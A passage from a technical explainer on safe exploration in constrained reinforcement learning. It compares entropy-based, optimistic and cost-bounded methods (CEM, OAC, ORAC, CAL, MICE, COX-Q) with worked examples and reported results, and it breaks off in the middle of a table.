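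Suppose the robot can use four streets, one of which is the service lane. Without a cost limit, the method would spread the robot's time evenly, putting it in the lane for 100 steps of a 400-step run, ten times the limit of 10. The most even spread within the limit is 2.5% of the time in the lane and 32.5% on each other street. The exponential of this spread's entropy is 3.28, equivalent to visiting 3.28 streets equally, compared with 3 if the robot avoids the lane. In this example, each extra lane step up to the limit raises entropy, so the robot uses all 10. Under a soft limit that can be useful, since the cost critic gets about ten unsafe transitions from each run.

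Yang and Spaan's algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), applies such a limit with a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of runs, it estimates the state entropy from the distances between visited states and their nearest neighbours, then updates the policy towards higher entropy and lower cost. The policy update uses discounted cost, which is less noisy, but the algorithm adjusts the multiplier using the undiscounted cost of the runs, so the engineer can set the limit per run without converting it to a discounted value. Yang and Spaan report that starting from the resulting policy improved safety and sample efficiency on later tasks.

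The multiplier causes oscillations here, as it usually does. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) replace it with a fixed penalty weight, β. They maximise the joint entropy of states and actions, minus β times the square of any constraint violation. They compared this method with a primal-dual method on a small grid world and on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole without leaving a set range.

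| Task and method | Late checkpoints within 0.01 of the limit or below it |
|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed penalty | 92% |
| Grid world, primal-dual | 51% |
| Cart and pole, fixed penalty | 94% |
| Cart and pole, primal-dual | 53% |

On the cart task, cost rose towards the limit as entropy increased, as the street example suggests. The percentages cover only the end of training (the last 1,000 and 500 updates), so they exclude the cost incurred earlier in training. The penalty weight needed little tuning. Once it was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further mainly slowed learning. The convergence proof covers only finite problems. Its bound on the number of runs grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64.

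An engineer with a trusted controller but no cost function could use another version of the method, in which Wolf and colleagues limited how far the agent's visits could diverge from those of a reference policy. As they loosened this limit, the agent covered the space more evenly.

Rewarding agents for entropy need not increase harm. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) combined a bonus for varied observations with safety constraints on individual agents and on the team. The method matched or beat common baselines on the tasks and reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50%.

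### Restricting exploration only near danger

An agent that is cautious everywhere can stop exploring altogether. Doan, Le and Ta (2025) demonstrate this in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, using three small grid worlds where an agent must cross streams of lava and earns a reward only at the goal. They start from an earlier method that learns a safety score from related tasks. This method classifies an action as unsafe if the action's score is below the average for that state, and usually replaces it.

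Some action nearly always scores below average, even in an empty room. If turning left, turning right and moving forward score 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0, the method blocks moving forward, although all three are harmless. In the tests, the agent using this method stayed near its starting point and earned no reward.

Doan and colleagues add a check on the state before the check on the action:

1. A neural network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Contrastive learning trains it to give similar embeddings to two safe states or two unsafe ones, and distant embeddings to a safe and an unsafe state. States one step away from lava count as unsafe.
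2. The agent keeps a buffer of up to 100 embeddings of unsafe states it has visited.
3. At each step, it measures the average distance between its current embedding and ten from the buffer. If the distance is above a threshold, it explores freely. Otherwise, it checks the proposed action and replaces an unsafe one 95% of the time.

The agent's actions are restricted near lava, but it still adds varied actions from safe places to the buffer. It visited every part of the grid in the task that Doan and colleagues mapped, and it had the highest return on two of the three tasks. It caused far fewer violations than agents without a safety check, but more than the agent that never left its corner.

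The evidence is limited because each task was run only three times, and returns varied widely on two of the tasks. The safety score was also trained on two of the three test environments. A more basic weakness is that the check treats any state unlike the recorded dangers as safe, so a robot whose recorded dangers all involved lorries would explore freely beside an open trench.

### Optimism about reward

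Optimistic methods use the disagreement among critics to decide which way to explore. Ciosek and colleagues designed optimistic actor-critic (OAC) to fix a weakness they found in SAC. To avoid overestimating rewards, SAC trains two reward critics and uses the lower prediction. If that lower estimate has a false peak, the policy concentrates around it with less noise, so the agent stops trying the actions that would expose the error. An entropy bonus keeps the noise from vanishing but does not direct extra exploration to where the critics are wrong.

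OAC still uses the lower estimate to train the critics and the target policy. It chooses actions with a separate exploration policy, which it recalculates at every step.

It first computes an optimistic estimate, or upper bound, of each action's value:

Q_UB(s, a) = μ_Q(s, a) + β σ_Q(s, a)

Here μ_Q is the average of the two critics' predictions, σ_Q is half the gap between them, and β sets the degree of optimism. If the critics predict 50 and 54 metres, μ_Q is 52 and σ_Q is 2. With β = 4, the approximate upper bound is 60 metres.

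Next, OAC computes the gradient g of Q_UB at the target policy's mean action m_T. The gradient points in the direction that raises the upper bound fastest. If m is close to m_T, changing the action from m_T to m raises the bound by about gᵀ(m − m_T).

OAC then looks for the mean m with the largest gain, but limits how far the exploration policy may differ from the target policy. It measures the difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The gain depends only on the mean, so changing the covariance Σ (the size and shape of the noise) would use up the allowance for nothing. With the same Σ for both policies, the limit is

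½ (m − m_T)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − m_T) ≤ δ

At the best m, the gradient of the gain is proportional to the gradient of the left-hand side. Hence g = κ Σ⁻¹(m − m_T) for some positive κ, or m − m_T = Σg/κ. Substituting this into the limit gives κ = √(gᵀΣg / 2δ), so the exploration policy's mean is

m_E = m_T + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

For a single action variable, the shift is √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction that increases the upper bound, however steep the slope. When δ = 0.5, it is one standard deviation.

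The mean action of the robot beside the service lane was two standard deviations inside the boundary, which gave 23 crossings per 1,000 steps. If the critics' estimates suggest a shortcut through the lane, OAC moves the mean one standard deviation closer to the boundary, and crossings rise to 159. An equal shift away from the boundary would reduce them to 1.3. OAC has no cost critic, so the reward estimates alone determine the direction.

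Ciosek and colleagues compared OAC with SAC on simulated robots without safety constraints. The clearest gain was on the hardest task, a running humanoid, where OAC reached a return of 5,033 ± 147 and SAC reached 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). On the other tasks, OAC did somewhat better or about the same, or the results varied too much to tell. Replacing the upper bound with the lower one, but keeping the shift, reduced performance on the humanoid and made little or no difference elsewhere. Much of the benefit on easier tasks may therefore come from shifting towards better actions, with or without optimism.

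### Optimism about cost

A cautious agent can also be wrong about which route is dangerous. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), which extends OAC to agents that must limit rare, severe costs.

It measures severe costs by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes:

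CVaR_q = (1/q) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u from 1 − q to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of outcomes do not exceed. Suppose a path costs 20 with probability 0.15 and 2 otherwise. Its expected cost is 4.7, which satisfies a limit of 5. The worst 5% of trips all cost 20, so CVaR at 5% is 20 and breaks the limit. The worst 25% consist of the 15% that cost 20 and another 10% that cost 2, so CVaR at 25% is 12.8. If CVaR at 5% is within the limit, at most 5% of trips can exceed it.

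ORAC builds on Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), whose cost critic predicts a whole distribution of costs. It trains several such critics. The predicted distribution covers chance events, and disagreement among the critics covers epistemic uncertainty. At every step, ORAC chooses an action as follows:

1. It computes an optimistic reward estimate Q̂_R, the same upper bound as in OAC.
2. For each quantile (point in the cost distribution), it takes the average of the critics' predictions and subtracts β_C times their standard deviation. Averaging the worst quantiles gives an optimistic tail cost Q̂_C, which is low where the critics disagree.
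3. It adjusts the Lagrange multiplier to λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Q̂_C)), where d is the cost limit.
4. It shifts the mean action along the gradient of Q̂_R − λ̄ Q̂_C, adds the target policy's usual noise and stores the transition.

For example, suppose a safe path always has a cost of 4 and the limit is 5, but two poorly trained critics predict costs of 3 and 9. Their average is 6, so an agent that relied on it would avoid the path. Their standard deviation is 3, and with β_C = 2 the optimistic cost is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0. If λ is 3, the adjusted multiplier is max(0, 3 − 5) = 0. ORAC then ignores cost when choosing its direction, so it may try the path and correct the critics.

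ORAC's adjusted multiplier has the same form as the augmented Lagrangian in CAL, λ + c (J_c − d), with c set to 1, but it uses an optimistic cost estimate instead of CAL's cautious one. Because the formula adds a cost to a multiplier, changing the units of cost changes the balance between reward and safety.

ORAC's shifts can be large early in training. McCarthy and colleagues' formula uses a step length of δ instead of √(2δ), so their initial setting of δ = 4 moves the mean action by four standard deviations, a KL divergence of 8. δ then falls to zero over training. If the critics had not yet learned about the service lane, a shift of that size could move the mean action from two standard deviations inside the boundary to two outside, and 98% of steps would cross it.

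### GuardedMaze: when caution misses the safer route

McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in GuardedMaze, a small maze with two paths to the goal. The short path has a cost of 20 if a guard is present and 2 otherwise, and the agent cannot tell in advance whether a guard is there. The long path always has a cost of 4. The cost limit of 5 applies to the worst 5% of episodes. Only the long path satisfies this limit, but an agent that considers only the average cost should take the short one.

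Each method trained ten times for 500,000 steps.

| Method | Found the long path (guard probability 0.15) | Found the long path (guard probability 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0% | 0% |
| WCSAC | 60% | 30% |
| ORAC | 100% | 80% |

SAC limited only the average cost and took the short path every time, as expected. WCSAC avoided the short path but could get stuck without reaching the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long path's cost and being too cautious to collect the data that would have corrected the estimate.

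Ten runs per setting is a small sample. If WCSAC and ORAC were equally reliable, a gap as large as either of these would arise by chance somewhat less than one time in ten. Both gaps favour ORAC, so chance is unlikely to explain them together. The designers also had to add a small reward in one corner of the maze to draw agents towards the long path, which early agents had not explored enough.

McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC converged faster at a guard probability of 0.15, averaging 230,000 steps compared with 308,000 for WCSAC. These averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without its four failures, WCSAC averaged 180,000 steps, so its successful runs were faster than ORAC's. At a guard probability of 0.10, successful runs averaged 250,000 steps for WCSAC and about 204,000 for ORAC. ORAC's main advantage in this maze is that it fails less often.

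### Smaller gains on larger tasks

The differences were less clear on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on CityLearn, where an agent manages a building's energy through random power cuts. The table gives results after training, with the spread across ten runs. "Tail cost" is CVaR over the stated share of worst episodes. Its limit was 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 720 in CityLearn.

| Task and tail | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Tail cost, WCSAC | Tail cost, ORAC |
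|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst 50% | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| PointGoal1, worst 25% | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| PointButton1, worst 50% | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| PointButton1, worst 25% | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |
| CityLearn, worst 5% | −1,418 ± 119 | −1,299 ± 57 | 700 ± 39 | 703 ± 26 |

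If the spreads are standard deviations, none of the Safety-Gymnasium differences is as large as two standard errors. The reward gain in CityLearn is nearly three standard errors, so it is more convincing. During power cuts, the temperature also left the comfort band on a smaller proportion of steps with ORAC (0.65 ± 0.03) than with WCSAC (0.70 ± 0.04).

ORAC's results also depend on its settings. On PointButton1 with the worst 50%, McCarthy and colleagues tried four other degrees of optimism, with four runs each, and the tail cost was above the limit for all four (10.3 to 14.3). ORAC had a lower tail cost than WCSAC with two cost critics (9.9 and 15.5) but a higher one with three (14.6 and 10.8).

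### What optimism costs during training

In GuardedMaze, too much caution can keep an agent from discovering the safer route. However, McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce a safe policy at deployment. They report only test costs in their results tables.

In the driving experiments described earlier, ORAC caused about two to three times as many unsafe events during training as COX-Q, the cost-bounded method of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also found that ORAC-style exploration increased the safety cost during training on robot-running tasks with a speed limit. On navigation tasks, the algorithm performed about the same with or without optimistic exploration, and errors in the cost estimates mattered more.

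Optimistic exploration does not always prevent an overcautious final policy. In Li and colleagues' overtaking scenario, ORAC ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test runs, while no other method did so more than twice. Each method was trained only once in that scenario, so the failure may not be typical.

Agents that explore with a learned model of their environment face a similar trade-off. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) illustrates how searching only policies already known to be safe can miss the best policy.

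### Choosing among the methods

An engineer can combine these methods, and ORAC itself uses SAC's random policy as well as optimism.

| Method | Variety it adds | Effect on training cost | When to use it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | Small variations on known behaviour | Predictable if the margin and noise are known | Fine adjustment well away from hazards | Steady crossings near a boundary |
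| Entropy bonus | Several actions of similar value | Rises with the entropy weight | Several routes are good and precision matters little | Failure where only a few actions work |
| Novelty or prediction-error bonus | Rarely visited or unpredictable places | Can pay the agent to enter hazards | Rewards are rare and a simulator is available | Repeated visits to random or dangerous places |
| State entropy with a cost limit | An even spread over states | Tends to use the whole allowance | The task is unknown and harms can offset one another | Cost swings around the limit |
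| Contrastive state check | Free exploration in states judged safe | Lower near remembered dangers, unprotected near new ones | Dangers look alike and labelled examples exist | Accidents in unfamiliar surroundings |
| Optimism about reward (OAC) | Actions that might earn more | Can rise sharply, since it ignores cost | Hazards are absent or another system blocks them | Crossings wherever a shortcut looks possible |
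| Optimism about reward and cost (ORAC) | Actions that might earn more or prove safer | Often higher, with no guarantee | A cautious agent is stuck and training accidents are tolerable | Low test cost but many accidents in training |

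## Correcting cost estimates that are too low

The agent relies on its cost critic to judge which actions are safe, whichever exploration method supplies the data. Cost critics tend to predict less cost than the agent then incurs because, as in the example of the junction with ten possible headings, a policy that looks for low predicted cost tends to pick the actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

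### Why the errors make danger look safe

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among four actions that each have a true cost of 10. The critic's estimate for each is off by 2, and is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the estimates are right on average. The robot picks the lowest of the four. That estimate is 12 only if all four are too high, which has a chance of 1 in 16, and otherwise it is 8. The expected minimum is therefore

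(15/16) × 8 + (1/16) × 12 = 8.25

If the limit is 9, the robot's choice appears to meet it 15 times out of 16, although none of the actions does.

Wu and colleagues argue that off-policy Lagrangian methods underestimate cost only when the multiplier is above zero, because only then does the policy try to lower predicted cost. They add that temporal-difference learning can then make a small error large. If every update adds a new error of −0.05 and the discount factor γ is 0.975, the errors can build up to −0.05 / (1 − 0.975) = −2.

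As Wu and colleagues point out, a reward critic whose estimates are all off by the same amount still ranks actions correctly. But the same error in a cost critic can put its estimate on the wrong side of the cost limit and so move the Lagrange multiplier in the wrong direction.

Wu and colleagues measured the error by running SACLag's current policy for 100 episodes at intervals during training and averaging the discounted cost. The critic's predictions were far below that average on both example tasks. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* reports the same test with 1,000 episodes for CPO and PID Lagrangian. Their critics also consistently underestimated the cost. Both methods are on-policy, so fresh data does not remove the problem.

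More training on each transition doesn't remove the underestimation either. When Wu and colleagues gave rival off-policy methods up to 20 updates per step, the methods earned more reward but were no better at staying within the cost limit.

### How low and high errors persist

Now suppose that one of the four actions is better than the critic predicts, and the limit is still 9.

| Action | True cost | First estimate | Estimate after the robot has tried A and B |
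|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 11 |

The robot tries A, exceeds the limit and corrects its cost estimate for A. B then looks best, so the robot tries it and exceeds the limit again. After that it alternates between A and B and never tries D, the only action within the limit. Caution also kept some agents in GuardedMaze from finding the safer path.

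With a lookup table, the corrections to A and B would last. With a neural network, every update also shifts the predictions for other actions, so the policy can keep choosing actions whose costs are newly underestimated, and the robot commits another violation before each estimate is corrected.

High cost estimates spread less than low ones because the temporal-difference update uses the action the policy would take next, and the policy avoids actions with high predicted cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* therefore treats some overestimation near known hazards as useful, since it keeps the agent away from them. Far from hazards, overestimation only prevents the agent from exploring.

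### CAL's margin for disagreement

To get its cautious cost estimate, CAL trains several cost critics on the same data from different initial weights. It replaces the single estimate with

Q̂_c = average of the critics + k × their standard deviation

where k sets the degree of caution. The familiar turn and the unknown alley from earlier both had an average predicted cost of 3.0, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 2.4. With k = 0.5, the turn's estimate becomes 3.1 and the alley's 4.2, so the policy now prefers the turn.

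The margin also counteracts the tendency to select actions whose costs are underestimated. The table shows the chance that at least one of the four earlier actions, which each cost 10, appears to meet the limit of 9. Each critic's errors are again plus or minus 2.

| Estimate | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| One critic | 94% |
| Average of six independent critics | 37% |
| Average of six independent critics, plus 0.5 standard deviations | 6% |
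| The same formula, if all six critics make identical errors | 94% |

Averaging helps because six independent critics rarely all err in the same direction. The margin corrects most of the remaining cases, in which five critics are too low and one is too high. If the critics share their errors, their standard deviation is zero and the formula adds no margin.

### How the augmented Lagrangian holds the policy near the limit

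A higher estimate still has to affect the policy quickly. CAL's augmented Lagrangian, described earlier, does this by changing the multiplier as soon as the estimate moves away from the limit d. With a constant c, the effective multiplier is

λ̃ = max(0, λ − c (d − Q̂_c))

Suppose λ is 2, c is 10 and d is 10. A cost estimate of 10.1 gives an effective multiplier of 3, and an estimate of 9.9 gives 1. At 9.8 or below, the multiplier is zero and the policy is trained on reward alone. The plain Lagrangian method, with a step size of 0.001 and an excess of 0.1, would need 10,000 updates to raise λ from 2 to 3.

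This quick response also makes accurate estimates more important. An error of 0.2 in the estimate changes the effective multiplier by 2, which equals λ in this example.

Wu and colleagues argue that the margin and the quick response support each other. The changing penalty keeps the policy near the limit, so the agent gathers more data on the behaviour it will actually use. The critics' estimates for that behaviour then differ less, the margin shrinks, and the policy can use more of the true allowance. On a hopping robot and on PointButton2, a button-pressing task, the differences between the critics' estimates fell towards zero during training, and the cautious estimate moved closer to the measured cost.

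### What happened without the margin or the quick response

With k = 0, CAL violated the limit far more often. On PointButton2 and CarButton1, a similar task for a simulated car, its policy still exceeded the limit at the end of training. Increasing k generally lowered both training cost and test cost, but a very large k also reduced reward. Wu and colleagues set k to 0.5 on every task except one, where they used 0.8.

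With c = 0, cost and reward swung so much that the agent did worse on both. A larger c reduced the swings but made reward grow more slowly, because the policy faced a heavy penalty whenever it tested the cautious boundary. The right value was 10 on most tasks, 100 for a four-legged robot and 1,000 for two other running robots, so an engineer will probably need to tune c to the units of reward and cost.

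The number of critics mattered less. Using more critics generally lowered cost, and the benefit was clearer on a harder button-pressing task than on the two easier ones.

In the advertising trial mentioned earlier, CAL's caution did not reduce the payments it was meant to maximise. The bidding policy stayed fixed for a week at a time, so a bad estimate could cause harm for a week before anyone corrected it. In the fourth week, CAL missed return-on-investment targets at a rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. Its payments were more than twice those of the next best method.

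### When all the critics are wrong together

CAL's cautious estimate depends on how much its critics disagree. Early in training on PointButton2, the estimate did not exceed the true cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being so rare in that task that the critics struggled to learn them. If nearly every transition in the buffer has a cost of zero, six critics can all predict about 0.1 for entering the service lane. The standard deviation of their predictions is then close to zero, so raising k barely changes the estimate.

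Shared training targets can also make critics agree. SL-SAC, the algorithm in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026), adds random noise to each update of the reward critics to keep their estimates different. Adding noise to the cost critic's updates made it unstable, with inaccurate predictions and more violations, so SL-SAC trains that critic without it.

Another common safeguard is to use the higher of two cost critics' predictions. This reduced the underestimation in *Controlling Underestimation Bias*'s tests but did not eliminate it, because the two critics' errors remained correlated.

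### Predicting the worst outcomes

CAL's margin allows for missing data, but costs also vary by chance. WCSAC therefore applies the limit to CVaR, the average cost of the worst share q of outcomes. To estimate it, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, use one network to predict the mean cost Q_c and another to predict the variance V. Treating the distribution as a bell curve gives

tail cost = Q_c + (φ(z) / q) √V

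where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point that cuts off a share q of the curve. For the worst 10%, the factor in brackets is about 1.75. An action with a mean cost of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 has a tail cost of 11.3, which breaks a limit of 10. More data should shrink CAL's margin, but this one remains for as long as the outcomes are random.

A bell curve can underestimate rare, very high costs. The two-action agent from earlier has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest, so its mean cost is 10 and its standard deviation is 30. For the worst 10% of episodes, the formula gives a tail cost of 63, but the true figure is 100. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the bell curve may underestimate cost. They offer a more cautious version that uses quantile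 regression to learn points of the distribution directly. COX-Q also uses quantile critics.

The estimate of tail cost is more sensitive to errors when the tail is smaller. Keswani and colleagues prove that a root-mean-square error of δ in the predicted quantiles can cause an error of up to δ/√q in the tail cost, where q is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the error can be up to about 3.2δ.

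*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) retested the bell-curve version on four simulated running robots, with three training runs each and a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 0, 4.5, 34.3 and 179.8. The robot with a tail cost of 4.5 had a return of −683, so it was safe but had not learned its task. The retest fixed the multiplier at 5, whereas the original algorithm adjusts it, so the critic may not be the only cause of these failures.

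Training with a stricter cost limit is a much simpler remedy, and it sometimes worked. Tetteh and Fleming trained an ordinary SAC agent with a Lagrange multiplier and an average-cost limit of 10 or 5, then tested it against the real limit of 25. On two of the running robots, this produced a policy that stayed within the real limit even in its worst episodes. They tried each setting only once.

### Setting the penalty from measured costs

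WCSAC adjusts the multiplier on its cost penalty using the critic's estimate of tail costs, so an underestimate early in training keeps the penalty too weak. SL-SAC instead adjusts the multiplier using the average of the highest costs measured in recent episodes. In tests by Keswani and colleagues on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs on each, SL-SAC had the lowest average cost on seven.

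On a walking robot, SL-SAC's cost was 5.1 and WCSAC's was 29.1, against a limit of 25. On PointGoal1, SL-SAC had the higher cost, 16.9 compared with 3.2, but twice the return. SL-SAC also trains its reward critics differently, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of measured costs.

Setting the multiplier λ from measured costs corrects λ but not the critic's cost predictions. If the critic predicts a cost of zero for entering the service lane, the penalty for doing so is λ × 0, however large λ becomes. In navigation tasks crowded with hazards, Tetteh and Fleming set λ from the worst of the last ten training episodes. As the penalty increased, return fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130. Other kinds of constraint also failed in these tasks, so the hazards may occupy places the robot has to cross.

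### MICE: remembering where the danger was

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), the method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias*, raises cost estimates near dangerous states it has recorded. It works with on-policy algorithms and has versions for CPO and PID Lagrangian.

1. MICE stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. A fixed random projection compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving distances.
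2. At every step, MICE finds the ten stored states closest to the current one and computes an intrinsic cost:

   c_I = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) )

Here l is the distance to a stored state and ξ is 0.001. If all ten states are at distance 0, c_I is 3.2, and it falls to 0.95 at distance 0.1 and 0.1 at distance 1. MICE then normalises these values.
3. The critic learns from the target c + β c_I + γ Q_c(s′, a′), where c is the actual cost and β weights the intrinsic cost.
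4. MICE estimates the critic's error, ε, by comparing its prediction with the discounted cost of sampled runs. It then sets β to max(0, γⁿ (β − α ε / c_I)), where α is the critic's step size and n counts the updates.

For example, suppose β is 0.5, α is 0.1 and c_I is 1. Ignoring the factor γⁿ, an underestimate of 2 raises β to 0.7 and an overestimate of 2 lowers it to 0.3. The factor γⁿ makes the extra cost fade, so the critic can eventually converge to the true cost. With γ = 0.99, γⁿ is below 0.01 after 500 updates.

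The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four speed-limited robots, with six training runs of 10 million steps each and a cost limit of 25. The results appear as learning curves rather than totals. On the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the limit much less than the baselines, with similar or better returns. On the speed-limited robots, it stayed within the limit throughout training, while Saute RL and a related method kept to the limit about as well but had lower returns. MICE's cost predictions came close to the true costs, which the researchers measured over 1,000 episodes.

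Raising the predicted cost uniformly did not work as well as adding the intrinsic cost. When constants of 3, 5 or 15 replaced the intrinsic cost, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This supports the idea that the extra cost has to be added in the right places.

The theory supports the method less strongly than the experiments do. The convergence proof assumes a lookup table and unlimited visits to every state and action, including the dangerous ones. Another result bounds how far one update can take the cost above the limit. With the settings used in the experiments, this bound allows an excess of 1,400 times the largest expected cost advantage (the extra predicted cost of the new policy's actions in any state), minus the total intrinsic cost. An advantage of 0.1 would permit an excess of about 140.

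MICE also depends on the agent reaching unsafe states. Its memory holds those from the previous policy, so it may have little to store once the agent has become safe.

### The same count, used to repel

MICE uses the similarity formula from Never Give Up, an exploration method whose novelty bonus shrinks as visits to similar states increase. MICE instead counts only visits to dangerous states and adds more cost as that count grows.

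| Place | Novelty bonus | CAL's margin | MICE's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar safe street | Small | Small | Near zero |
| Service lane, after many visits | Small | Small | Large |
| Alley the robot has never entered | Large | Large, if the critics disagree | Near zero, unless it resembles a recorded danger |

MICE therefore offers little protection against a new kind of hazard. CAL's margin might help there, but it doesn't help with a familiar hazard whose cost all the critics underestimate. An off-policy agent could plausibly combine the two methods, although neither paper tests this.

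### Checking predictions against measured cost

An engineer can test a cost critic directly by comparing its predictions with what happens:

1. Freeze the critic and the target policy. Run fresh episodes without any extra exploration noise, which would add costs that the critic does not try to predict.
2. Record the critic's prediction for the first action of each episode. Afterwards, add up the episode's costs using the critic's discount factor.
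3. Subtract the measured total from the prediction and average the differences. A negative average means that the critic underestimates cost.

Suppose the average prediction over 100 episodes is 2.0, the average measured cost is 2.5, and the per-episode differences have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 0.2, so the gap of 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a gap half as large with the same confidence would take 400 episodes.

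Discounting matters in step 2 for the same reason it did when setting the limit. With γ = 0.99, 25 hazard steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode have a discounted total cost of only about 2.5.

The average difference can be near zero even when the critic makes dangerous errors. If the critic is 0.2 too high in 95 episodes and 3.8 too low in the other five, the average difference is exactly zero. Grouping the results by place and looking at the largest underestimates can help reveal such errors. Predictions made partway through an episode are also worth checking, as long as enough steps remain for the discounted total to settle. With γ = 0.99, a cost 300 steps ahead still counts for about 5% of its full value.

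A tail critic is checked differently. If it predicts the cost that 10% of episodes should exceed, then about 10 of 100 new episodes, give or take 3, should exceed that cost. If 25 do, the prediction is too low.

If predicted cost matches measured cost but both exceed the limit, the problem lies in the multiplier or the policy update. If CAL's estimate is too low and its critics disagree, a larger k may be enough. If the estimate is too low but the critics agree, the agent needs data from the places where they are wrong.

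The check covers only actions that the policy takes. In the earlier example, it would confirm the estimates for A and B but would not reveal that D's true cost is 7, not the estimated 11. The engineer has to try some of the avoided actions, in a simulator or under supervision, to find such errors.

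## Limiting each exploratory step by the cost budget

A cost critic can help train the target policy and also limit how far exploration strays from it. In optimistic actor-critic (OAC) and ORAC, the exploration policy shifts the mean action by a distance that doesn't depend on how close the predicted cost is to the limit. Li and colleagues' COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning) shortens the shift when the predicted cost would otherwise exceed the limit.

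COX-Q starts from OAC's formula for the exploration policy's mean action, which can be written as

m_E = m_T + η Σ g

where m_T is the target policy's mean action, Σ is the covariance of its noise, g sets the direction of the step and η sets its length. OAC always uses the largest η that the KL bound δ allows. COX-Q corrects the direction first and then works out how long the step may be.

### Choosing a direction

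At every step, COX-Q computes three gradients at the target policy's mean action: g_r of an optimistic (high) reward estimate, g_c of an optimistic (low) cost estimate, and g_m of the average cost estimate.

If the average predicted cost is within the limit d, COX-Q follows g_r and considers only reward. (The paper's pseudocode uses g_r − λg_c here, which is nearly the same when the Lagrange multiplier λ is close to zero.)

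When the predicted cost is above d, Li and colleagues require a direction that neither raises the cost estimate nor lowers the reward estimate. The direction that raises the Lagrangian fastest, g_raw = g_r − λg_c, can fail either requirement. The reward term can outweigh the cost term and lead the agent to even higher costs when λ is small, while a large λ can make the step reduce reward along with cost.

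Write ⟨a, b⟩ for aᵀΣb. A small step along g changes the reward estimate by η⟨g_r, g⟩ and the cost estimate by η⟨g_c, g⟩, so the signs of these two products reveal any conflict. COX-Q then uses the closest direction to g_raw that meets both requirements:

- If reward would fall, g* = g_raw − (⟨g_r, g_raw⟩ / ⟨g_r, g_r⟩) g_r.
- If cost would rise, g* = g_raw − (⟨g_c, g_raw⟩ / ⟨g_c, g_c⟩) g_c.

Each formula removes just the part of the direction that does the harm.

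For example, suppose an action has two components, Σ is the identity matrix and δ is 0.125, so the longest permitted shift is √(2 × 0.125) = 0.5. The reward gradient is (1, 0), the cost gradient is (1, 1) for both cost estimates, and λ is 2. The raw direction is (1, 0) − 2 × (1, 1) = (−1, −2). Its dot product with the reward gradient is −1, so it would lower the reward, and the correction adds (1, 0) to give (0, −2). Scaled to the permitted length, the step is (0, −0.5), which cuts the predicted cost by 0.5 and leaves the predicted reward unchanged. An uncorrected step of the same length would have cut the predicted cost by 0.67 but lowered the predicted reward by 0.22.

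With λ = 0.2, the raw direction is (0.8, −0.2), which would raise the cost. The corrected direction is (0.5, −0.5), which raises reward and leaves cost unchanged. With these gradients, the raw direction needs no correction for any λ between 0.5 and 1.

### A sign error in the published formula

Li and colleagues' Lemma 1 also has a formula for the case where reward would fall and cost would rise at once:

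g* = g_raw − μ_r g_r + μ_c g_c

Here μ_r and μ_c are non-negative multipliers. The signs of both multiplier terms are wrong. The derivation in the paper's appendix starts from a condition that leads to g_raw + μ_r g_r − μ_c g_c, but its last line also switches the signs.

The error does not affect COX-Q, because this case can't occur. Since g_raw = g_r − λg_c,

⟨g_r, g_raw⟩ − λ⟨g_c, g_raw⟩ = ⟨g_raw, g_raw⟩ ≥ 0

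If reward fell and cost rose, the left-hand side would be negative. The signs would matter to an engineer applying the lemma to another starting direction.

### Setting the length of the step

Let r be the remaining allowance, which is d minus the average predicted cost, and let s = ⟨g_m, g*⟩ be the rate at which the predicted cost rises along the chosen direction. COX-Q sets the step length as follows:

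| Predicted cost along the step | Current prediction | Step length |
|---|---|---|
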